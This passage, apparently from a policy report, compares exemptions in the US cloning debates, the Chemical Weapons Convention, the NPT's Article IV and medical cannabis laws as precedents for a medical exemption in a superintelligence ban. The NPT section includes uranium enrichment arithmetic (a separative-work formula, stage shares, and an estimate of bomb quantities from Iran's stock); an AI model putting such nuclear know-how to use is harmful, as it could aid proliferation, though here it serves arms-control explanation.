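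| Year | Ban on both kinds | Ban exempting research | Difference in votes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 265–162 | 178–249 | −87 |
| 2003 | 241–155 | 174–231 | −67 |

This comes close to measuring coalition gain directly, and the gain was negative both times. But the exemption wasn't the only difference, since Greenwood's version would also have expired after ten years. Members who wanted a total ban also knew they would get a vote on one if they rejected the substitute. More of them might have accepted Greenwood's version if it had been the only ban on offer. In 2001 the two versions together received 443 votes in favour, although only 427 members voted each time. If the same 427 voted both times, at least 16 of them supported both versions.

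### Who the exemption won, and who it lost

Medical groups supported the research exemption, but such support is hard to find in the debate on superintelligence. About 70 associations, companies and universities belonged to the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research, according to National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002). They included the American Medical Association and groups for people with Parkinson's disease, diabetes and paralysis. Senator Zell Miller said he supported the bill exempting research because his son had diabetes and his late mother had Alzheimer's.

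Senator Orrin Hatch, who had long voted against abortion, co-sponsored a version of that bill and spoke of patients who had come to him for help. It is less clear that the promise of medical benefits won his vote, since biotechnology executives had named him their legislator of the year two years earlier.

However, these groups worked much harder to stop the total ban than to pass the partial one. In 1998, when the Senate had a similar pair of bills, the biotechnology industry officially supported the one that exempted research. The Center for Genetics and Society recounts that the industry made no effort to pass that bill once the stricter one had failed. Privately funded research cloning was already legal, so the industry didn't need a new law to continue it.

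In *Patient, Medical Research Groups Express Disappointment with House Vote* (2003), the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research blamed the House for making a ban on reproductive cloning impossible that year. Its president was grateful that the Senate would block any bill against therapeutic cloning. President Bush had also promised to veto any bill that allowed research cloning. The University of North Carolina's *Case Overview, Human Cloning* concludes that supporters of an exemption for research cloning were more content with the existing law than those who wanted a total ban.

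The exemption drove away the National Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion group that had led the early campaign against cloning. The committee believed that an embryo was a human life, so it wanted to ban the research that the Senate bill exempted. Its legislative director, Douglas Johnson, called the bill "worse than no legislation at all". The bill allowed laboratories to create cloned embryos but forbade anyone to implant them, so in his view it required their deaths.

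Some left-of-centre groups that supported abortion rights also opposed research cloning and asked for a moratorium. They feared that wealthy parents would one day use the technology to modify their children.

Weldon's side also had a practical objection. According to BioCentury's *Broad anti-cloning bill introduced*, the original bill declared that a ban on reproductive cloning would be nearly impossible to enforce once laboratories had cloned embryos. Transferring an embryo to a womb is simple and would happen in private between doctor and patient. Someone with no moral objection to embryo research could still reject the exemption for this reason.

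### The Senate deadlock

The Senate never voted on either bill. In June 2002 it was about evenly divided, with around 12 senators undecided, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. Each bill needed 60 votes. The majority leader, Tom Daschle, who favoured research cloning, offered to hold a vote on the total ban, then one on the partial ban. Sam Brownback, the total ban's sponsor, refused.

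Brownback feared that if his total ban failed, its supporters would vote for the partial ban to get some restriction on cloning. Suppose 44 senators preferred each bill and 12 were undecided. If the total ban lost, the partial ban could reach 60 votes by adding 16 of Brownback's 44 supporters to its own 44, without any of the undecided senators. Johnson might have thought a partial ban worse than nothing, but Brownback evidently doubted that all his fellow senators agreed.

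Both sides in the Senate looked for a compromise but found none. Arlen Specter and Tom Harkin, who supported research cloning, considered adding more controls to their bills, while Brownback and his co-sponsor Mary Landrieu tested support for a temporary ban. That summer, the President's Council on Bioethics favored a four-year moratorium by 10 to 7, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006). Nine members had at first supported research cloning under regulation, but two of them switched to the moratorium to allow more discussion, though neither had an ethical objection to the research.

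Disagreement over research cloning did not by itself prevent states from banning reproductive cloning. By April 2006, 13 states prohibited reproductive cloning. Six of these also banned research cloning, while California and New Jersey expressly permitted it. In Congress, the same disagreement coincided with a 60-vote threshold and a threatened veto.

### A treaty that became a declaration

UN talks broke down over the same exemption. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty that would ban reproductive cloning and leave research cloning for later. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, the two countries believed that a ban on both could never win enough agreement. The New Atlantis, an American journal, called the plan a "transparent ploy", arguing that the second step would never get enough support.

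CBS News reported that Costa Rica, the United States and about 50 other countries wanted to ban all cloning that used human embryos. Costa Rica's foreign minister said his country couldn't accept creating embryos in order to destroy them. Britain said it would never join a treaty that banned therapeutic cloning.

In November 2003, the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone debate on human cloning for two years. The General Assembly later shortened the delay to one year. According to the Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005), supporters of a total ban always had more votes than their opponents, but never enough for a binding worldwide treaty. By the end of 2004, the negotiators had settled for a nonbinding declaration.

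The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The text asks countries to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Several governments feared that others would read this as a total ban. South Africa found the wording deliberately ambiguous and considered therapeutic cloning consistent with it. France and Germany, which had jointly proposed a treaty on cloning, voted on opposite sides.

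The roll call in the United Nations press release is a poor guide to governments' views on the exemption. Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus. India, China and France also voted against it, though all three said they opposed reproductive cloning. Nearly every government wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but no binding international ban resulted because they couldn't agree on what else to prohibit.

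### Britain's growing list

In 1990, Britain's Parliament debated a bill with two alternative clauses, one allowing licensed research on human embryos and the other excluding it. Members voted according to conscience and chose to allow it. The resulting law permitted research on embryos less than 14 days old. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK parliament approves embryo stem cell research*, it allowed only research into infertility, miscarriage, serious genetic conditions and new forms of contraception.

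In 2000 an expert group led by the government's chief medical officer recommended allowing embryo research for more purposes. The government proposed adding research into the development of embryos, research into serious disease, and the use of either kind of knowledge to develop treatments. The Commons agreed by 366 votes to 174 in December. In January 2001 the Lords voted 212 to 92 against waiting for a select committee's report, and then approved the change. The new rules allowed scientists to try therapeutic cloning, as *British Parliament Approves New Rules* (Vogel, 2001) explained before the Lords voted. In 2004 the regulator gave a team in Newcastle permission to start this work.

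Opponents called this a slippery slope. "Serious disease" covers far more research than infertility does, and ministers made the change by regulation, which Parliament could accept or reject but not amend. Even Michael Fabricant, an MP who supported the regulations, complained that the minister hadn't explained why the change didn't need a new Act.

The minister, Yvette Cooper, replied that the 1990 Act had given the government the power to extend the list in this way. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, she also cited two five-hour debates before the vote and said officials could recall no regulation that had received so much debate. The law's drafters had therefore expected the list to grow, and the evidence came from an expert group rather than licence applicants. The 14-day limit stayed in place. Later in 2001 Parliament also made it a crime to place a cloned embryo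 in a woman, which strengthened the ban on cloned babies in the same year that the research exemption widened.

On this evidence, the change was an openly debated extension, not a loophole. Whether it was a correction depends on what the 1990 limits were for. If Parliament wanted to prevent cloned babies and keep research under control, the extension did not undermine those aims. Someone who valued the limits because they protected embryos would reasonably call it creep, however long MPs had debated it. The list was not the last thing to change. By 2008 MPs were considering another bill, and House of Commons Library (2008) discussed human-animal hybrids among the scientific uses of embryos.

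### Poisons with a lawful purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its negotiators couldn't simply ban poisons, because industry needs many of them. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now an ingredient in plastics. The treaty therefore excludes toxic chemicals that their owner intends for "purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

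- peaceful work, including industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity as a weapon, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The condition on types and quantities limits relabelling. A company can't rely on its claim that it wants a chemical for making ink if it holds a hundred times more than its ink factory could use. *Fundamental Provisions*, an explanation of the treaty by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the government body that applies it, describes this objective test as protection against abuse of the test of intent.

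The rules are stricter for the chemicals the treaty lists as most dangerous, which include sarin and mustard gas. A country may have no more than one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most of the production must take place at a single small facility under international inspection. Other sites may each make up to ten kilograms a year for research or medicine. One of the nitrogen mustards on the list is also a cancer drug. Drafters of an AI ban could copy the treaty's purpose clause but not its weight limits.

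### The chemical industry and the Senate

The US chemical industry helped to shape the chemical weapons treaty and then campaigned for it. The 1996 Los Angeles Times article *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* reported that the industry had taken part in the negotiations to protect American business interests, and that the Chemical Manufacturers Association supported ratification unconditionally "as a result". Although the article was arguing for the treaty, it directly links the treaty's terms to the industry's support, and that kind of link is missing from the campaign for a superintelligence ban. The drug companies' association also asked the Senate to approve the treaty, according to the Congressional Record.

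Industry also wanted ratification because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American firms could have lost foreign customers if the Senate had refused. Opponents thought the terms were too friendly to trade. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned that cooperation on peaceful chemistry could become a "Poison for Peace" programme that spread weapons, and also argued that the treaty would burden business.

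On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* (1997). Treaties need two-thirds, so it would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted no. We can't tell how many senators voted yes because of the industry's support, since the country's most senior general also favoured the treaty and the United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons. Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force* adds that two leading Republicans, George Bush and Bob Dole, supported it, and that President Clinton promised to withdraw if the spread of chemical weapons threatened US security.

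### The exemption for police

The treaty's most serious dispute over an exemption concerned law enforcement. The treaty lets police use tear gas, as they do in many countries, but did not make clear whether they could also spray drugs that act on the brain. In 2002 Russian forces released such a drug into a Moscow theatre where armed attackers were holding an audience hostage. The US government says the drug killed 129 hostages.

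The United States later accused some countries of using the police exemption to hide work on weapons. The US State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report* names Iran and Russia as the governments of concern. If the accusation is right, they relabelled weapons work as police work, but the accusation comes from a rival of both countries.

On 1 December 2021 the treaty's members decided that spraying drugs of this kind as an aerosol does not qualify as law enforcement, a purpose the treaty permits. The vote was 85 to 10, and the OPCW (2021), which oversees the treaty, listed 52 countries as sponsors. According to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, the State Department said the vote had effectively ended the exemption. That is true only of these aerosols, since police may still use tear gas against rioters.

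Countries narrowed this exemption by reading the same words more strictly. But this took until 19 years after the Moscow siege, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* points out that the countries that voted no, including Russia, may not consider themselves bound. The police exemption was harder to contain than the industrial one because a police force lawfully spraying a drug over a crowd is doing something much like a gas attack, while a factory turning phosgene into plastic is not.

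### Why the outcomes differed

Nobody who wanted to abolish nerve gas objected to plastics or cancer drugs, so the chemical treaty lost few supporters over its industrial exemption. The cloning exemption, however, permitted what some of the ban's most active supporters considered wrong, so they could accept it only by giving up their main reason for wanting a ban.

The two industries also had different things to protect. Chemical companies had factories, products and customers, so they benefited from a treaty that declared their business lawful. National Journal noted that most of the biotechnology firms whose chief executives lobbied on cloning depended on investors' hopes rather than sales. These firms also had less to gain from a new law, because their research was already legal.

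Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. The cloning debate was tied to abortion, and the armed forces supported the chemical treaty. The Senate also had one finished treaty to accept or refuse in 1997, whereas in 2002 it had two rival bills and a dispute over which should come first.

A superintelligence ban looks more like the chemical treaty on the first difference, because most of its campaigners praise medical AI. But the practical objection from the cloning debate still applies. Once a company has lawfully trained a very capable medical model, stopping it from making the model more general might be as hard as stopping a private clinic from transferring a cloned embryo.

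AI companies also differ from the chemical firms of the 1990s because they want to build what the ban would forbid. They might therefore endorse the version with an exemption but not help it pass, as the biotechnology industry did in 1998.

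## Peaceful nuclear use under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Civil nuclear work is harder to separate from weapons than most industrial chemistry, because a plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make material for the core of a bomb. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has protected civil nuclear work since 1970, so there are more than fifty years of evidence about an exemption for a technology with both peaceful and military uses.

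### The bargain

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices".

Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they don't divert nuclear material from peaceful work to weapons. Members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to them only if the IAEA can monitor its use.

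The exemption in Article IV of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives all members an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep their promises about weapons. Countries with the technology also agree to help the others. A medical exemption from a superintelligence ban would match this only if it required the leading AI companies to share their medical models.

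### How far the right won members

The first American and Soviet drafts, from 1965, had no article on peaceful use. The two governments included one in their matching drafts of August 1967, after countries without nuclear weapons complained that the treaty might hold back their industries. Mexico then pressed successfully for a stronger duty to share technology.

West Germany and Japan had large civil nuclear plans and worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil plants to inspection too, so that foreign competitors wouldn't be at a disadvantage. The negotiators also let countries make inspection agreements jointly, which allowed western Europe to keep its own inspectorate, Euratom, alongside the IAEA. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

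These concessions probably helped, but both countries also depended on American military protection, and the United States wanted them to join. Nobody offered them a finished treaty without Article IV, so we can't tell whether they would have refused one. The exemption did little to win over some other countries. Brazil and Argentina wanted to set off their own nuclear explosions for purposes such as digging canals. The treaty forbade such explosions, and both countries stayed out until the 1990s. India objected that five countries could keep their weapons.

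Article IV probably drew more countries into the treaty than it kept out, since no government is known to have rejected the treaty because the article was too generous. The treaty now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). That number is consistent with looser terms attracting more countries, but it doesn't show how many joined because of them.

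Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 more countries might have them within a decade (Knox and Squassoni, 2021), while the US Defense Department predicted eight more. Only nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only country to have joined it without nuclear weapons and later built them.

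### How lawful work leads towards a bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb typically uses about 90 percent. Raising the proportion is called enrichment, and the same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs.

Going from 4.5 to 90 percent may sound like most of the job, but it is only about a quarter of it. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They first give a kilogram of uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235 the value

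V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x) / x)

The work needed to turn F kilograms of starting material into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of leftovers is then

W = P × V(product) + T × V(leftovers) − F × V(starting material)

Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193 units of work if the final waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 and the plant reuses the leftovers from later stages. The work divides like this:

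| Stage | Work units | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 4.5% | 147 | 76% |
| 4.5% to 60% | 43 | 22% |
| 60% to 90% | 3 | 2% |

A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done about three-quarters of the enrichment needed for a bomb. It would still have to rearrange its centrifuges, shape the metal and build a working weapon.

Plutonium, another route to a bomb, forms inside any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant can extract it from the used fuel. A power company may want to recycle the plutonium as fuel, but a government could put it in a bomb. Japan lawfully owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is eight kilograms.

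Article IV doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing, but many governments accept that members may do both under inspection. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) claims a right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle". Critics reply that a right to nuclear energy needn't include every way of producing the fuel, especially when a country could buy it more cheaply.

Inspections may not give enough warning either. Sokolski, an American non-proliferation analyst, argues that a country could make weapons-usable material even in a plant it had declared, and that inspectors might not notice in time.

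Under Article X, a member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain its reasons to the UN Security Council but doesn't need the council's permission. The country's engineers keep what they have learned, even if a supplier's contract entitles it to reclaim its equipment.

A government may also benefit from being close to having a bomb without building one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* gives the example of Yugoslavia, which had reactors and a small reprocessing plant by 1966. In 1977 one of its generals said publicly that the country had the technological capacity to meet its military needs.

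### North Korea's way out

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but relied more on secrecy than on Article IV. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), it had started building a reactor at Yongbyon around 1980 and didn't formally tell the IAEA about it until 1992. American intelligence found the site in 1982 but took another two years to realise how well it suited plutonium production. By 1992, the IAEA believed North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

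In 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day of the notice period left. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. The agreement collapsed. In January 2003 North Korea claimed it needed only one more day to complete its withdrawal, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

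This is good evidence that Article X is weak, but poorer evidence against a right to civil nuclear power, because North Korea had no working power programme. Miller notes that satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to its reactors.

### Iran's claim to a peaceful programme

Iran has used Article IV much more openly. It built enrichment plants, including one at Natanz that an opposition group exposed in 2002, and said they were for peaceful purposes. In December 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment, but Iran continued. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent in a 2015 deal with six world powers, which replaced the order. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran was enriching to 60 percent by 2021.

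Iran's Bushehr power station runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5 percent, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. A few research reactors use much more highly enriched uranium, so Iran's 60 percent stock isn't proof of a weapons programme, but Bushehr doesn't need uranium enriched to that level. The IAEA estimates the stock at 441 kilograms. By the calculation above, this could yield about 286 kilograms at 90 percent, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each.

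On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran responded with a law suspending cooperation with inspectors. In TRT World's *After suspending cooperation with IAEA, what’s next for Iran*, one analyst called this "a softer version of withdrawal". The article also said the IAEA had not found enough evidence that Iran was trying to build a bomb.

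A second war began in February 2026. In September the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reports 23 votes in favour, with Russia, China and Niger against. Al-Ahed News belongs to Hezbollah, an ally of Iran.

JNS reports that by mid-November inspectors hadn't returned to the three sites bombed in June 2025. The IAEA said it didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether the plant contained nuclear material.

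Iran was still a member of the treaty in late November. Its foreign ministry said nobody had notified it of a decision to leave, although a senior clerical body had asked the authorities to discuss leaving and lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors couldn't demand access to bombed sites until the IAEA condemned the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. He denied that Iran was trying to hide anything.

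Article IV gave Iran a peaceful justification for enriching uranium, which it kept using even while the Security Council was ordering it to stop enriching. Critics say Iran used this exemption to get close to a bomb, while Iran objects that its plants were attacked even though they were inspected, which gives it less reason to accept inspection. Other countries now know much less about what Iran is doing with the enrichment capacity it built.

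### India's "peaceful" bomb

India, which never joined the treaty, used peaceful nuclear assistance to make a nuclear device. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for the reactor. India promised both countries that it would use their help for peaceful purposes. It then extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in the device, which it set off in the Rajasthan desert in May 1974.

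India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had broken no promise. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, admitted in 1997 that the device was a bomb.

This was relabelling, and India's agreements with its suppliers made it easier because they defined permitted use by its purpose. The NPT's drafters had anticipated the problem. A nuclear device for digging a harbour could also destroy a city, so Article II bans all nuclear explosives, whatever their intended use. India's argument would have contradicted the treaty's text.

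### Does civil assistance spread weapons?

Political scientists disagree about how typical India is. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

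However, a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civil help, so the agreement might be a sign of its plans rather than their cause. Four critics replied to Fuhrmann in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, has linked the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help: enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

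Miller objects that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller therefore counted reactors instead of agreements, and calculated how often countries with and without reactors started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000.

| Country's situation in a given year | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
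| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

Including reactors under construction reverses the result, but these percentages are based on very few weapons programmes. The 0.51 percent represents four programmes in 780 country-years, and the 0.17 percent represents one in 592. Iran is among the four, although its civil programme was dormant when it began work on weapons.

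Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes weapons easier to build. After Miller allowed for this, countries with a reactor operating or under construction had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. If a country without reactors had a 0.2 percent chance of starting a programme each year, odds 1.4 times as high would raise its 30-year chance from about 6 to about 8 percent. A strong industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven.

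Miller also asked whether a civil programme helped countries finish a bomb. Four of the nine countries that pursued a bomb while they had a nuclear power programme succeeded (44 percent), compared with three of the eight that had no power programme (38 percent). Counting North Korea as having a power programme would widen the gap to 50 percent against about 29 percent, so the result depends heavily on how one country is classified.

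Miller left out research reactors, which countries use for training, science and making isotopes. India used one to develop its bomb. His results are therefore reassuring about power stations but not about everything Article IV permits. He and Fuhrmann could both be right if power stations add little risk while training and research reactors add more.

In explaining his numbers, Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also attracts spies and inspectors and leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or got stricter safeguards on them.

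If he is right, the peaceful exemption did limited damage partly because governments expected it to be abused. Similar pressure might limit abuse of a medical AI exemption if developers needed chips from a few cooperative suppliers. But a developer that already had the chips would be harder to cut off than a power station that needs new fuel every year or two.

### Tighter rules under the same text

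The NPT is very hard to amend, and Article IV still has its original wording. Its members struggle to agree even on a joint statement. Their 2026 Review Conference ended on 22 May without one, the third such failure in a row, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference's president had written four drafts. The last obstacle was apparently an American demand to mention Iran's nuclear programme, as reported in Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The treaty stayed in force, but the members did not resolve the argument over fuel-making.

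Governments have nevertheless made peaceful nuclear work harder to use as cover for weapons programs. The most complete change concerned Article V, under which the nuclear powers would carry out peaceful nuclear explosions for the benefit of members without nuclear weapons. The United States tried 27 such explosions and the Soviet Union more than 120, for purposes including digging canals and extracting gas. Radioactive fallout and high costs made them unattractive, and no country received one under Article V. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It isn't yet in force, but in 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of it.

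Suppliers restricted the technology that Article IV seems to promise. After India's nuclear test, they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Miller writes that in 1978 the United States began requiring customers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, including those it hadn't supplied, and that the group followed in 1992. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reports that American agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan went further and ruled out making nuclear fuel. Cleary adds that the State Department soon seemed reluctant to call this the standard for other countries.

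In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret enrichment programme. They had missed it while mostly checking the material that countries declared. In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. More than 140 countries have brought it into force.

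The suppliers also loosened their rules in 2008, when they exempted India from the requirement to accept inspections at all its nuclear facilities. This let India buy civil reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT. The suppliers had first adopted their rules in response to India's nuclear test, and the United States, which had done much to tighten them, led the campaign for the waiver.

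### The same right, more dangerous technology

The waiver for India was exemption creep in the suppliers' rules, not in the NPT. Article IV still covered the same activities, but as technology improved and knowledge spread, those activities brought more countries closer to a bomb.

In the 1960s the main enrichment method needed enormous plants that used as much electricity as a city. Centrifuges need far less space and power. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp, who found that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and hide them. The right to peaceful nuclear energy therefore protects more dangerous abilities now than it did in 1970, even though its wording is the same and suppliers and inspectors are stricter.

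A medical AI exemption could follow the same course unless its computing limit fell as training became more efficient. A limit can also fail when the agreement behind it breaks down. The 2015 deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment, but Iran began to exceed the cap in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew.

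## Medical cannabis laws and wider legalisation

American bans on cannabis have not lasted as well as the NPT, which still forbids members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them more than fifty years after it exempted civil nuclear power. States first exempted patients from their cannabis bans, and in 24 of those states voters or legislators later ended the ban for all adults.

Adult-use laws let any adult buy cannabis much as they buy alcohol. They replace the ban instead of widening its medical exemption, so they aren't exemption creep in the strict sense. But a medical exemption could weaken a ban either way, since officials might stretch it, or it might make the public so used to the product that the ban loses support.

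### From California to 24 states

In November 1996, 56 percent of California voters voted to let patients use cannabis on a doctor's recommendation, although federal law still banned it for every purpose. When Barack Obama became president in 2009, 13 states had medical laws and none allowed adult use, according to Third Way's *America’s Marijuana Evolution*. Colorado and Washington voted to legalise adult use in 2012. By Donald Trump's first inauguration in 2017, 28 states had medical laws and eight had adult-use laws.

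Ohio became the 24th state to legalise adult-use cannabis in November 2023, and no state has done so since. Voters in Florida, North Dakota and South Dakota rejected adult-use measures a year later, according to Ballotpedia's *History of marijuana ballot measures and laws*. Medical cannabis laws continued to spread, to Nebraska in 2024 and Georgia in 2026. In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) counted 39 states with medical cannabis laws in its *Medical Marijuana State-by-State Overview*. The Marijuana Policy Project, a reform group, counts 41, mainly because the two organisations classify restricted programmes differently.

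No state has reversed the legalisation of adult use either. In November 2026, 74.4 percent of Massachusetts voters voted against repeal, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *The Week In Weed* (2026).

Federal law now treats medical cannabis differently from adult-use cannabis. Schedule I of the Controlled Substances Act is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical cannabis and any marijuana product approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the less strict Schedule III. Adult-use cannabis stayed in Schedule I, as Taft's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* explains.

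The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) then held a hearing on whether to move the rest. Both sides were waiting for the judge's decision in early November, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). Opponents have also asked a federal appeals court to reverse the medical order, and Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026) reports that final briefs in that case aren't due until February 2027.

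### How medical programmes widened

California's exemption was broad from the start. The 1996 law named several serious illnesses and then added "any other illness for which marijuana provides relief". This left each doctor to decide who qualified, and a patient turned away by one doctor could try another. *Long term marijuana users seeking medical cannabis in California (2001–2007)* (O'Connell and Bou-Matar, 2007) cites an estimate that 250,000 to 350,000 Californians had a doctor's recommendation for cannabis by then.

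The study covered 4,117 applicants, whom it describes as long-term users. A critic would say they were recreational users relabelled as patients, but the study cites evidence that some people use cannabis to treat their own stress and anxiety. Either way, voters had approved the broad wording, so the large number of patients is weak evidence that the exemption grew beyond what they approved.

Other states started with narrower laws and widened them. Trumble's *What Election Day Meant for State Marijuana Laws* reports that Montana's voters expanded a limited medical programme in 2016. In 2024 Delaware let doctors recommend cannabis to anyone they thought would benefit, even if they had no condition on the state's list.

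Several states began with an even narrower exemption, for extracts with almost no THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis. Missouri allowed such extracts for epilepsy in 2014, medical cannabis in 2018 and adult use in 2022. Alabama, Mississippi and Utah also moved from extracts to medical cannabis but have not legalised adult use. FSMB lists eight states that still allow only low-THC products.

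Medical laws also created companies with money to spend on politics. In Florida, the medical cannabis company Trulieve paid for most of the 2024 campaign to legalise adult use, which raised roughly $150 million. The ballot measure won 56 percent of the vote but needed 60. In 2026, Louisiana legislators considered a pilot programme that would have let existing medical facilities sell adult-use cannabis, according to the City of Los Angeles. The proposal failed, but it would have given those facilities a much larger market without new competitors.

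Wealthy donors who favoured drug reform paid for much of the 2012 campaigns in Colorado and Washington, so company money doesn't explain the first adult-use victories. In later adult-use initiatives, the year of the vote predicted success better than campaign spending did.

The federal order gives shops that sell both medical and adult-use cannabis a new reason to record more customers as patients. Federal tax law stops sellers of Schedule I drugs from deducting ordinary expenses such as rent and wages, but this rule no longer applies to medical sellers. Suppose a shop buys cannabis for $5 million, sells it for $10 million and spends $4 million on rent and wages, leaving a profit of $1 million. At the 21 percent corporate rate, it would owe $210,000 if all its sales were medical and $1.05 million, more than its entire profit, if they were all adult-use.

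### The wedge claim

Opponents of legalisation have long said that reformers used sympathy for patients to help legalise cannabis for everyone. Keith Stroup founded the reform group NORML in 1970 to seek full legalisation, and he told Cannabis Business Times (2016) that he had expected legalisation to take about ten years. In *A Founder Looks at 50*, Stroup (2020) recalls realising early on that the movement would need doctors to change how the public saw the drug. Opponents often quote a 1979 report in *The Emory Wheel*, a student newspaper, that he called medical use "a red herring to give marijuana a good name".

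Other campaigners had different aims. Dennis Peron, who led California's 1996 medical cannabis campaign after his partner died of AIDS, believed all cannabis use was medical and opposed the state's 2016 adult-use measure.

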